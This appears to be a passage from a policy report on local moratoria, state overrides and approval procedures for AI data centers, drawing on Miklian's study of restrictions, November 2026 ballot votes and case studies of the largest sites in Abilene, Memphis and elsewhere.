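Morrow County's officials paid $2,000. Susan Myers, who directs the ethics commission, said education is one of its main missions. Education is a sensible response to an unpaid volunteer who misunderstands a form, but less so to someone who owns a fifth of a company that does business with the applicant. A state could keep small fines for honest mistakes and require officials to give up whatever they gained from a decision in which they hid an interest.

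## Pauses, local bans and higher governments that override them

A county that has no requirements for data centers, or no longer trusts the ones it has, can stop taking applications while it writes new requirements. This pause, called a moratorium, blocks both usual routes to approval. Staff cannot approve a campus that meets every published requirement, and the board cannot vote on one that needs a hearing.

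### Which projects a pause stops

A pause usually exempts projects whose developers have already applied. In March 2026 the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, voted unanimously for a 180-day pause on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but it kept the old rules for two projects already in permitting (Miklian 2026, *Data Center Constructions in the United States*). Independence, Missouri, likewise exempted a project by the company Nebius that it was already reviewing. Such a pause does not help residents who campaigned for it to stop those projects.

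If the invented county copied Birmingham's terms, a developer who applied to build the 300-megawatt campus a day before the cutoff could proceed as before, but applying a day later would mean waiting about six months. Under the earlier assumptions about the project's value, that wait would cost $48 million, and a one-year pause would cost $95 million. Either pause might cost the developer almost nothing if the campus had to wait four years for its grid connection anyway.

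Some pauses cover pending applications as well as new ones. DeKalb County, Georgia, for example, stopped accepting, granting and denying applications for 100 days in 2025. Pauses also vary in length. Ypsilanti, Michigan, chose 60 days and Eagan, Minnesota, chose a year, while the pause in Harvey County, Kansas, runs to the end of 2028. These examples come from Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*.

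Pauses often last beyond their first end date. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027 a few days after the November 2026 elections. Memphis's council split 6 to 6 on an 18-month pause, then passed a 135-day pause by 7 to 5. Boise, Idaho, adopted a pause on very large data centers even though nobody had applied to build one.

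How useful a pause is depends on what officials do during it. Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, point out that local governments can build on existing work. For example, Cuyahoga County, Ohio, has published recommendations that include how to recognize a data center described in vague terms such as "light industrial".

### The law of pauses

A local government's power to adopt a pause depends on its state. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota have statutes that expressly allow pauses on development, and Minnesota limits the initial period to a year. Elsewhere a city may have to rely on its police power, the general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. New York's attorney general has accepted the police power as a basis for reasonable pauses, and Louisiana courts have taken a similar view of zoning power. Pennsylvania's supreme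 court rejected that view in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), holding that the power to enact a zoning ordinance does not necessarily include the power to suspend one.

Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which local governments have only the powers the state grants them, much like Texas counties, so Loudoun County's pause is legally doubtful. Front Royal, Virginia, adopted a pause anyway in June 2026, while Prince William County instead directed its staff to draft a zoning amendment that would end by-right approval. Maryland counties, by contrast, have home rule, which gives them broader authority to govern themselves. Venable reports that Montgomery County paused new permit applications for six months by executive order, and that Prince George's County adopted a two-year pause after a task force studied the subject.

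Landowners can also argue that a pause takes their property without compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), a planning agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban on all use of land is not automatically a taking. In each case, judges must weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. The Court added that a pause of more than a year may deserve special skepticism.

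The owner of the invented site would probably lose such a case over a one-year pause because the land can still grow crops. Harvey County's pause of more than 35 months is longer than the one at Lake Tahoe, but it too stops only one use of the land. A county can reduce its risk by keeping the pause short, exempting pending applications and allowing hardship exceptions. According to Columbia Law School, state law nearly always requires officials to explain why they need the time, set a definite end date and a nondiscriminatory scope, and give a valid public purpose.

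### How much do early restrictions stop?

Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, made the most detailed study so far of when local restrictions appear and whether they stop construction. He combined four public sources into an inventory of 2,191 data center projects and matched it to a separate inventory of local restrictions, mostly pauses. By October 2026, local governments in 445 counties, about one in seven nationwide, had adopted 603 restrictions, 534 of them in 2026. The totals are provisional because the compilers of the restrictions inventory searched systematically only from May to July 2026 and flagged 234 of the 603 records for further checking, but the increase is too large to result only from how the records were collected.

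More than half of these 445 counties (256) had no data center project in the inventory, and only 147 had one by the month of their first restriction. In nine others the project came later, and in the remaining 33 the order was unclear. Miklian takes this as evidence that councils prepare in advance. Some surely do, as Boise did, but some counties with no recorded project may have had one that officials knew about and had promised to keep secret.

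A known project still makes a restriction much more likely. About 27 percent of counties with a recorded project adopted one, compared with 10 percent of the rest. The effect is strongest in the first six months after an announcement, when 33 counties adopted their first restriction, compared with only nine in the next six months. In an average month, about 0.1 percent of counties adopt their first restriction. During the first six months after an announcement, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher than in comparable counties.

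To see whether restrictions stop projects, Miklian looked at 898 projects with a known announcement month. He counted a project as restricted early if any government in its county adopted a restriction in the month of the announcement or the next five months. He then divided the early-restricted projects by whether his sources recorded any protest or other opposition in the county before the restriction.

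| Projects | Number | Construction started | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early restriction, opposition recorded first | 71 | 17 | 24 percent |
| Early restriction, no opposition recorded first | 39 | 1 | 3 percent |
| All early restrictions | 110 | 18 | 16 percent |
| All other projects | 788 | 370 | 47 percent |

Most of the gap between 16 and 47 percent exists because the restricted projects were announced more recently. Developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so those projects had at most ten months to break ground. If restrictions had no effect, and 10 percent of the new projects and half of the older ones had started construction, about 21 of the 110 would have started. That is 19 percent, close to the actual 16 percent.

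When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for size, the gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.9. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 16.8-point reduction to a 2-point increase, so early restrictions may prevent a substantial share of construction or none.

Another problem is that the study matches projects to restrictions by county. When a city adopts a pause, the study counts every project in the surrounding county as restricted, although the pause has no force outside the city. It even counts the Nebius project, which Independence exempted. Leaving that project out raises the estimated gap to 8.8 points, and the interval still includes zero. The timing also makes it harder to attribute cancellations to the restrictions. Developers canceled 24 restricted projects, ten of them before the restriction and six in the same month.

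Projects in the table were least likely to start where nobody had recorded any opposition, the reverse of what Miklian had expected. After adjustment, the two restricted groups differ by 18.8 points, and this interval (6.7 to 31.1) excludes zero. Miklian suggests that residents often organize once a developer files for a permit, by which time the project is exempt from a pause on new applications. That is plausible, but the result depends on a group of 39 projects and on patchy records of protest. In a check of 100 entries from one of the opposition trackers, the sources fully confirmed the named group in only seven.

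The claims in the study's opening pages are firmer than these estimates. In the abstract, Miklian reports "a strong proximity spillover effect" between neighboring counties, but the test of whether shared opposition groups spread restrictions between counties rests on five adoptions, and he later calls it inconclusive. He also links local news coverage to more successful resistance, although counties with and without coverage of a project adopted restrictions at nearly the same rate (11 of 82 and 10 of 82). The word "successful" is part of the problem, because in the abstract it can mean that a county adopted a restriction. Elsewhere in the paper he distinguishes adopting a restriction from stopping a project, and only the adoptions are well documented.

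### The votes of November 3, 2026

Miklian identified 42 questions specifically about data centers on the November 3, 2026 ballots of 39 places in eight states. Voters chose the restrictive side every time, by between 60 and 88 percent of the vote, with a median of 77 percent.

Of the 42 ballot questions, 32 were binding and ten were advisory. Voters approved all 26 binding proposals for bans, pauses or conditions on developers and rejected all six that would have permitted or assisted a project. Party made little difference. Of the 38 places that could be matched to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. The restrictive side won 80 percent of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump had won 77 percent of the two-party vote, and 82 percent in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had won 65 percent.

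Other counts include one exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings for large projects (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Miklian probably left the vote out because the proposal covered large developments in general, and Harwood's mayor objected to treating the result as a referendum on data centers. By November 4, Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, had counted 47 local votes in 2026, and Harwood's was apparently the only one that did not favor tighter control.

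These places are not a random sample, since a question normally reaches the ballot only where people already care about it. But national surveys also find little support. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which only 11 percent of Americans said they would support an AI data center in their community.

Some of these measures are permanent bans. In June 2026 more than 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed one. Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban* describes it as probably the first such ban approved by voters in the country. Unlike a pause, a ban gives officials no deadline for writing better requirements. It also carries different legal risks. In a state like Michigan, it could expose a town to the kind of exclusionary zoning claim that Saline Township faced.

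### Estimates of blocked investment

News reports often measure local opposition in billions of dollars, and many of the figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports. Its researchers collect cases from local news, government filings, petitions and social media, and add up the announced value of every data center project that opponents helped to block or delay.

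The first total, in Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years to March 2025. Of the $64 billion, $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion was delayed. A project counts as blocked if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. It counts as delayed if it has fallen behind schedule while the developer still seeks approval. The total includes a delayed project's full value, however long the delay.

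One project accounts for most of the blocked investment. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan in Arizona in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area three months later. Data Center Watch treats the second plan as a separate project, so it still counts the first as blocked. Without the first plan, the blocked total falls to about $4 billion. The projects listed as delayed include a $3 billion, 300-megawatt campus in Powhatan County, Virginia, that officials had approved by a vote of 3 to 2.

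Later totals are much larger. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* counted 20 projects worth $98 billion, and its *Q1 2026* counted 75 worth about $130 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, the group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, more than half of the large projects it had begun tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The researchers warn that grid connections, incentives and market conditions also hold projects up, so the totals don't measure what opposition alone prevented.

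Another firm, Relae, counted only projects that stopped. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, worth $64 billion, compared with seven a year earlier. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and ended four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The count of 16 is a better guide to how often local governments say no than any of the dollar totals.

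### West Virginia's override

A developer's usual threat is to build somewhere else. Miklian observes that this works on officials who want the investment, but not on a council that wants the campus gone. Developers facing such a council have good reason to ask the state for help.

West Virginia went further than any other state with House Bill 2014, which Governor Patrick Morrisey signed in April 2025. The law bars counties and cities from adopting or enforcing rules that "limit, in any way" the creation or operation of a high-impact data center. It applies to projects that the state's commerce secretary has certified, according to the text published by the Legislature. Legislators justified the law partly by citing competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks.

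West Virginia's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025) exempts these projects from local rules, including zoning, noise and lighting limits, building permits, inspections and licenses. If the invented county were in West Virginia and the secretary certified the campus, the county could not enforce its 200-foot setback from houses or its nighttime noise limit, or inspect the buildings.

The state also takes most of the property tax from these projects, according to the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *West Virginia’s New Data Center Law Takes Money and Power* (2025), a fact sheet critical of the law. Elsewhere, tax revenue is the main thing a county can offer residents in return for the noise and traffic. A host county in West Virginia has less to offer them and no power to reduce the noise or traffic.

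The dispute has continued since the law passed. Democratic legislators called for changes in June 2026, and in August Morrisey and legislative leaders announced seven principles for the program and promised to protect water supplies and electricity customers (News and Sentinel, *WV leaders pledge ratepayer and water protections in new data center principles*, 2026). The governor's plan also promises communities a voice, but key parts of it lack the force of law, according to Johnson (2026) in *Morrisey’s data center plan promises communities a voice in the process*. In late October, local governments were still demanding oversight while the state kept developing projects, Johnson reported in *Data center construction continues despite local pushback*.

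### New York, Maine and the federal government

A state can also override a town that wants a data center. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the country's first statewide pause on data center permits. It applies to data centers of 50 megawatts or more and lasts up to a year while the state writes new regulations. A New York town that wanted the hypothetical campus would have to wait.

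Maine nearly did the same. Its legislature passed a statewide pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for one data center that already had approval. According to The Regulatory Review, she said she would otherwise have signed it. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that other governors and legislators have hesitated to follow New York, even though at least one city or county in most states has moved toward a pause.

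The federal government has not taken over siting. The Trump administration's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence calls for faster construction of AI infrastructure and asks Congress to override state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order says the proposed override should exempt state data center laws. But the order also directs agencies to look for funding they could withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group, noted that this part has no such exemption. Several leading House Democrats, by contrast, called for a national pause in November 2026.

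### England

English councils normally judge each large data center application against a local plan and national policy instead of approving it by right. A government minister can take over an important application or decide an appeal after a council refuses. In 2025 Angela Rayner, then the minister responsible for planning, approved a data center that the district council had refused. The site, at Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire, is on green belt land, where national policy restricts building.

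The government has also designated AI growth zones, where it promises developers help with electricity and planning. A designation shows where the government wants data centers but does not grant planning permission. England therefore has strong central control but few fixed rules.

### Does an override create a rule?

People who favor overrides often argue for uniform rules. Local governments have adopted 603 restrictions with different size limits, end dates and exemptions, and a developer comparing ten counties has to study each one that applies. A state could research a noise limit once and spare every county the expense, which is Kaplow's argument for rules. It could also stop each county from leaving data center campuses to its neighbors.

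Defenders of local authority reply that residents have the most say in local decisions. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a memo for local officials who want to stop or slow data centers, argues that companies rely on winning approval before communities can assess the risks. According to Miklian's summary, the planning scholar Justin Kollar found that officials and companies in Oregon negotiated taxes, utilities and land use together, so a project could look settled before residents had their hearing. On that evidence, local hearings already come too late, and removing them would leave residents with even less say.

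Both arguments have merit, but the first supports only an override that actually supplies a rule. Most of the examples don't.

| Override | Who decides | What happens to discretion |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia's law | The state commerce secretary | Moves up to the state; local rules lapse too |
| New York's pause | The governor | A fixed rule for up to a year: no permits at 50 megawatts or more |
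| Michigan's wind and solar law | The state utility commission, when local limits are too strict | Moves up, within limits set by statute |
| English ministerial decisions | A government minister | Moves up to the minister |
| De Boer's proposal for data centers | Local governments, using objective requirements | Shrinks; counties apply requirements instead of bargaining |

West Virginia's law is the clearest case of decisions moving from local government to the state. The *West Virginia Certified Microgrid Development Program* says that to certify a district for the private power systems that serve these campuses, the secretary must find that the project will have a "significant and positive economic impact on the state". That is a standard, as open to interpretation as "compatible with its surroundings". The law also overrides local noise limits and required distances, which are rules.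 Developers can move faster and avoid hostile county boards, but neighbors lose noise limits that anyone with a sound meter could check.

A state that wants uniformity could instead forbid bans and open-ended refusals, set a statewide noise limit and deadline, and let county staff enforce them. The hypothetical campus would then win approval if it met the limits, regardless of who was governor.

Moving discretion from counties to the state also changes the risk of corruption. A developer who dislikes one county's demands can try the next county, but has no alternative to the state's commerce secretary within that state. In Klitgaard's terms, the secretary has more of a monopoly than a county board and still has discretion, so the state needs stronger accountability. At a minimum, it should publish each application for certification, the evidence behind the decision and a log of who met the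 secretary about it.

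## Where the largest AI computing sites end up

A state that overrides its counties usually wants to attract data centers, and a town that bans data centers wants them built elsewhere. Both assume that the approval method affects where developers build. The locations of the largest existing sites can help test that assumption for frontier compute, the computing capacity that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models.

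### The largest sites in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of the largest AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its estimates cover 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11 gigawatts.

The table lists the five largest AI computing sites. The information on users comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which republishes Epoch's data. The last column gives each site's chips as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

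| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | IT power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Fayetteville, Georgia | Microsoft | Microsoft and OpenAI (both likely) | 636 MW | 769,000 |

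Together they hold more than a quarter of the power at the sites Epoch covers:

4,419 megawatts ÷ 15,700 megawatts = 28 percent.

The five largest sites have a much smaller share of all the world's AI computing. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that the 60 or so sites Epoch covered in July had the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. The five largest now have 4.85 million, about 11 percent of the July world total and a smaller share of today's.

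These figures are estimates, and New Carlisle could be larger than Colossus 2. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The ranking also changes quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record has moved between several companies and states. The largest planned site is Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, which is due to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

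Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. Epoch's site profiles list owners, users and power but not how each project got land-use approval, so testing the effect of procedure requires looking at individual sites.

### Abilene, Texas

OpenAI's largest campus is inside the city of Abilene, Texas. Most Texas counties cannot zone, but Texas cities can, so the counties' lack of zoning power does not seem to explain the campus's location. Compute Law Blog reports that the site was rezoned for heavy industry with a conditional use approval. If so, the largest AI data center in Texas went through discretionary review.

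The site was also chosen before there was a plan to use it for AI. Lancium, a Houston energy technology company, chose Abilene in 2021, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2024). Digital Money Box's *The City Of Abilene And Taylor County To Build $2.4 Billion Data* (2024) describes the original plan as a $2.4 billion campus that would run on renewable energy and host bitcoin mining. It would start at 200 megawatts, with room to grow beyond a gigawatt. When workers began clearing land for the first AI buildings in May 2024, the site already had a substation from 2022, and its developer had agreements with the city and county.

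Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts the first building in full operation by late September 2025, about 16 months after land clearing began. In September 2026 Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch estimates that the last two were running by November. The chips and buildings cost an estimated $31.2 billion.

A local observer interviewed by Construction Owners gave three likely reasons developers chose Abilene: open land, access to gas, wind and solar power, and an agreement to waive 85 percent of property taxes for ten years. He did not list quick approval, but he was guessing at the developers' motives.

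The tax relief is large. Oracle expects Abilene to receive about $30 million a year after the 85 percent property tax discount, according to Texas Standard's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*. If all of that were property tax, the full bill would be $200 million a year and the relief $170 million. Some of the $30 million comes from the influx of workers, so the relief is probably smaller. The influx has also strained the city's housing.

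The site is still growing, but not entirely for OpenAI. The company planned to expand it to 2.1 gigawatts, then moved the planned expansion elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site instead. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Abilene Building 9* (2025) lists a ninth building, estimated to cost $6.3 billion and due for completion in April 2027.

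State environmental officials will hold a public meeting in Abilene on December 21, 2026, about a draft air permit for the Longhorn Data Center in the surrounding county. The permit would allow 1,330 megawatts more generating capacity, according to Deceleration's *Abilene Longhorn Data Center Public Hearing Called for Dec. 21* (2026). The expansion could add nearly 6.8 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions a year.

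### Memphis and Southaven

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), built its first large site, Colossus 1, even faster. It filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 graphics processors in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. A factory already has a roof and roads. It usually has industrial zoning too, so a company that reuses one can often avoid the rezoning vote that gives a county board its bargaining power. The invented 300-megawatt campus is on farmland, so it can't avoid the vote this way.

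Colossus 2 is a few miles away. Land clearing began next to an existing building in February 2025, and the first group of chips was running by that October. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site grew from 239 megawatts that October to 946 by June 2026, and projects 1,531 megawatts in early 2027.

To get power quickly, the company installed gas turbines just across the state line, in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch suggests the company "possibly" did so to get faster approval. If so, the approval process moved the power plant a few miles but left the computers in Memphis. Residents near the turbines have to take their complaints to Mississippi officials, who have no authority over the data center that uses the electricity.

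The Memphis council recently paused new data center applications, which shows that the city's politics have changed since the factory became Colossus 1. The pause does not shut down sites that are already running.

### Does procedure decide the location?

The approval rules that officials are now debating cannot explain the locations of several of the largest sites, because those locations were settled before anyone proposed a huge AI campus there. The Abilene site was originally meant for bitcoin mining, and Colossus 1 occupies a former factory. Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to frontier AI in early 2025, as GlobeSt (2026) reports. These rules will matter more for sites that open in 2028 or later.

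OpenAI's Stargate program allows a closer comparison because one company is using sites with very different approval procedures. The sizes below are for the whole site, including cooling, and the dates are from Epoch's April 2026 review.

| Stargate site | Planned size | Land-use procedure | Main power source | Construction began | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | City rezoning and conditional use approval | On-site gas and the grid | Spring 2024 | Summer 2026 |
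| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | County has no general zoning power | On-site gas | Summer 2025 | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | County has no general zoning power | On-site, type unknown | Summer 2025 | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Township refused, then settled a lawsuit | The grid | Late 2025 | Late 2028 |

Saline Township's board refused the campus proposed there, yet construction began only about three months later than in the two Texas counties that had no power to refuse theirs. All three sites have the same planned completion date. The Shackelford County site is just across the county line from Abilene, so OpenAI is using sites with and without zoning in the same area. The comparison shows that some of the largest AI campuses are built where local officials can vote on them. It can't measure the effect of that vote, because four sites are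 too few and the list leaves out any projects that a refusal stopped.

Weak local powers may still be part of Texas's appeal. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) quotes the view that developers have found "a sweet spot" of limited regulation and enforcement. But Texas also has cheap land and plenty of gas. And Ohio and Virginia together have 14 of Epoch's sites, almost as many as Texas, even though many local governments there do zone.

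Access to electricity seems to influence location more. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), from a group critical of such plants, counts 177 gigawatts of gas capacity that developers plan to dedicate to data centers. That is almost nine times the total power capacity of Epoch's 99 sites, so many of these plants will probably never be built. But the plans show that developers are willing to spend heavily to avoid the wait.

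On-site power could make the approval procedure more important. A zoning dispute adds little delay when a developer already faces a long wait for a grid connection. But a developer that brings its own turbines could open in 16 months, so a year's delay over land or an air permit would postpone the opening by nearly a year.

The need for fiber-optic connections narrows the choice of region more than the choice of county. Epoch notes that many new sites cluster near major power infrastructure and fiber networks in the Midwest and South.

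Tax relief may matter less than developers suggest. The Real Deal (2026) reported that commissioners in Brazoria County, Texas, unanimously refused four ten-year exemptions from all property tax for a $3.5 billion project. The developer, Nightpeak Energy, planned two 310-megawatt data centers, each with its own gas plant. Weilbacher (2026) reports that the company will probably build anyway. If it does, the county would have gained nothing by granting the exemptions.

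Other Texas governments have been more generous. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, examined 53 local tax agreements for 34 data centers. The agreements guarantee 465 jobs, so local governments are giving up more than $2 million for each guaranteed job. A county needs to know whether the developers would have come without the relief, but it can learn little about that from these figures.

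Judging by this evidence, developers probably look first for places where they can get power and land soon, then choose among them based on approval procedures and taxes. A county with spare power can therefore ask more of developers than it may think. Offering by-right approval will not attract a frontier site to a county that lacks power.

### When a permissive state changes course

Texas also shows that decisions can be unpredictable even where local zoning is weak. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a grid audit that immediately paused approvals, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the grid operator said it would postpone a transmission study already under way.

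In September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to pause permits for data center projects as well, but two advocacy groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*).

Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a longer pause, but he remains governor until January 19. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the regulator approved 2.9 gigawatts of on-site gas plants within a few days in mid-November. Developers who expected stricter rules had good reason to hurry, as they did in Loudoun County before by-right approval ended.

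One of those permits lets SpaceX install 35 mobile gas generators. The company plans a $24 billion data center in Starbase, its company town, and *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (Garcia, 2026) describes the project as sidestepping the moratorium. The city commission will consider a property tax break on December 9. Two of its three members are SpaceX executives, according to *Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX's hometown* (Hiar and Webb, 2026). Starbase will hold a public hearing, but a hearing offers little protection when the applicant's executives hold most of the votes.

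### What happens to refused projects

Developers sometimes prepare for a refusal by applying in several places at once. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in Georgia have filed the same proposal in multiple municipalities to find the fastest approval or the most generous incentives. The finding comes from a half-day workshop of experts and residents in Atlanta, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

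Totals of "blocked" capacity are hard to interpret when developers apply in several places for a single campus. Suppose a developer wants one 300-megawatt campus and applies in three counties. If two refuse and the third approves, a tracker that adds up refusals would record 600 megawatts blocked, although the developer got the campus. If all three refused and the developer gave up, the tracker would record 900 megawatts, three times the real loss.

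Tract withdrew its Arizona plan and proposed it again nearby three months later, while Project Blue kept its site but changed its cooling system. In Indianapolis, Google withdrew a rezoning request minutes before the final vote, after at least 17 of the 25 council members had publicly opposed it. Painter (2026), an investment analyst, infers in *Data Center Investors Face Growing Risk From Local Opposition* that such opposition can force developers to relocate within or outside the state, but he names no new site for the Indianapolis project. Google said only that it looked forward to more growth in Indiana.

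Capacity can also move without a refusal, as OpenAI's did when it dropped the Abilene expansion. A large company with dozens of sites can put the computers intended for a refused campus into any of them, and no outsider would see the connection. Miklian's estimates don't capture such moves either, because they record only whether construction began on the original project.

Separating relocation from cancellation would take a record that follows the developer and the intended user instead of the parcel of land. It would need to include:

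- every application for the same capacity, with its date and size in megawatts
- requests to utilities, including duplicates in other states
- where the developer sent the chips, turbines and transformers it had ordered
- whether the replacement site was already planned before the refusal

The last item matters most because the second campus does not replace the first if the company would have built both. Texas already makes large customers disclose duplicate power requests within the state, so a regulator could assemble part of this record now. Researchers would also need to follow approved projects, since developers abandon some of those too.

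### Federal land and other countries

Building on federal land can reduce a local board's power over a project. In July 2025 the US Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. A campus there still needs electricity, water and air permits. None of the five largest AI computing sites is on federal land.

Outside the United States, the clearest evidence of very large sites comes from Malaysia. Two campuses in the state of Johor, Nusajaya and Kempas, had a combined 895 megawatts in AIAIAI.FYI's mid-November list, more than Abilene. The list gives no owner or user for either. China had only three of the 60 or so sites that Epoch covered in July, though Epoch says its coverage is incomplete.

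So far, the Gulf states have featured more in announcements of large AI data centers than in lists of operating ones. No Gulf site was among the nine largest operating sites in the November list. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Even if that phase opened on time, it would be about a sixth the size of Colossus 2.

Developers that build abroad may still face discretionary review. In Queensland, Australia, the state told a local council to hold off deciding on Anthropic's proposed 1.44-gigawatt campus for 60 business days, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026). The state is finishing its own data center rules and considering taking over the decision, much as a minister in England can.

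### What concentration means for governing AI

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and other compute governance researchers argue that computing hardware is a practical place to oversee AI because governments can detect it, count it and restrict access to it. Hardware at large sites is easier to detect and count. Epoch can estimate a campus's size from satellite images of its cooling equipment, but it finds sites below 100 megawatts much harder to track.

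The measured concentration of AI computing only partly supports this argument. The five largest sites account for 28 percent of the power Epoch tracks but only about a tenth of the world's AI computing. They may matter more than their share suggests, because a single large site makes it easier to train more capable models. Inspecting a short list of sites could be a starting point for a government worried mainly about the most advanced training, but not for one worried about everyday misuse of AI.

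Inspectors would also have to find out who is using the computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many can be used remotely. At Colossus 1, for example, SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of the computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Memphis can regulate the building's noise, but a national government that wants to know what a model can do has to deal with the companies.

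Concentration gives host governments leverage too. The governor of Texas issued an order that held up gas permits for almost two months, and a state with several of a company's main sites could use the same power to demand safety measures, more tax revenue or political favors. Companies can also gain leverage over their hosts, because a town that gets most of its revenue from one campus may hesitate to enforce its noise limit. Nobody has counted how often either happens with frontier sites, so any estimate is an inference.

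Colossus 1 and 2 together have 1,586 megawatts, about 10 percent of the power at Epoch's 99 sites. A storm or an attack that disabled both would disrupt SpaceXAI and Anthropic at the same time. Splitting a large site into smaller ones reduces the risk of losing all its capacity at once. If a 1,200-megawatt site has a 1 percent chance of a long outage each year, and its owner instead built four 300-megawatt sites that each had the same independent risk, the chance of losing at least one would rise to about 4 percent, but the chance of losing all four in the same year would be one in 100 million. This calculation would not apply to four sites that depend on the same gas pipeline, because their risks would not be independent.

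Smaller, dispersed sites can also use spare capacity on the existing grid, and each host bears less noise and construction. Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that the two companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts in September 2026 because their gigawatt projects were behind schedule. They wanted capacity sooner, not greater resilience, but a network of small sites could provide both. Such a network would be better suited to running models for customers than to the largest training runs, which need many chips working closely together.

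Approval rules can push developers toward one huge campus or many small sites. One campus is less trouble than fifteen small sites if each site needs its own hearing and vote, but small sites become more attractive if the strict rules start at a certain size. Fifteen separate 20-megawatt data centers would use as much power as the invented campus, yet each would fall below the 25-megawatt threshold in AEP Ohio's tariff, and most outside observers would miss them. A state could keep lighter local review for small sites and still require each company to report its total computing capacity across all of them.
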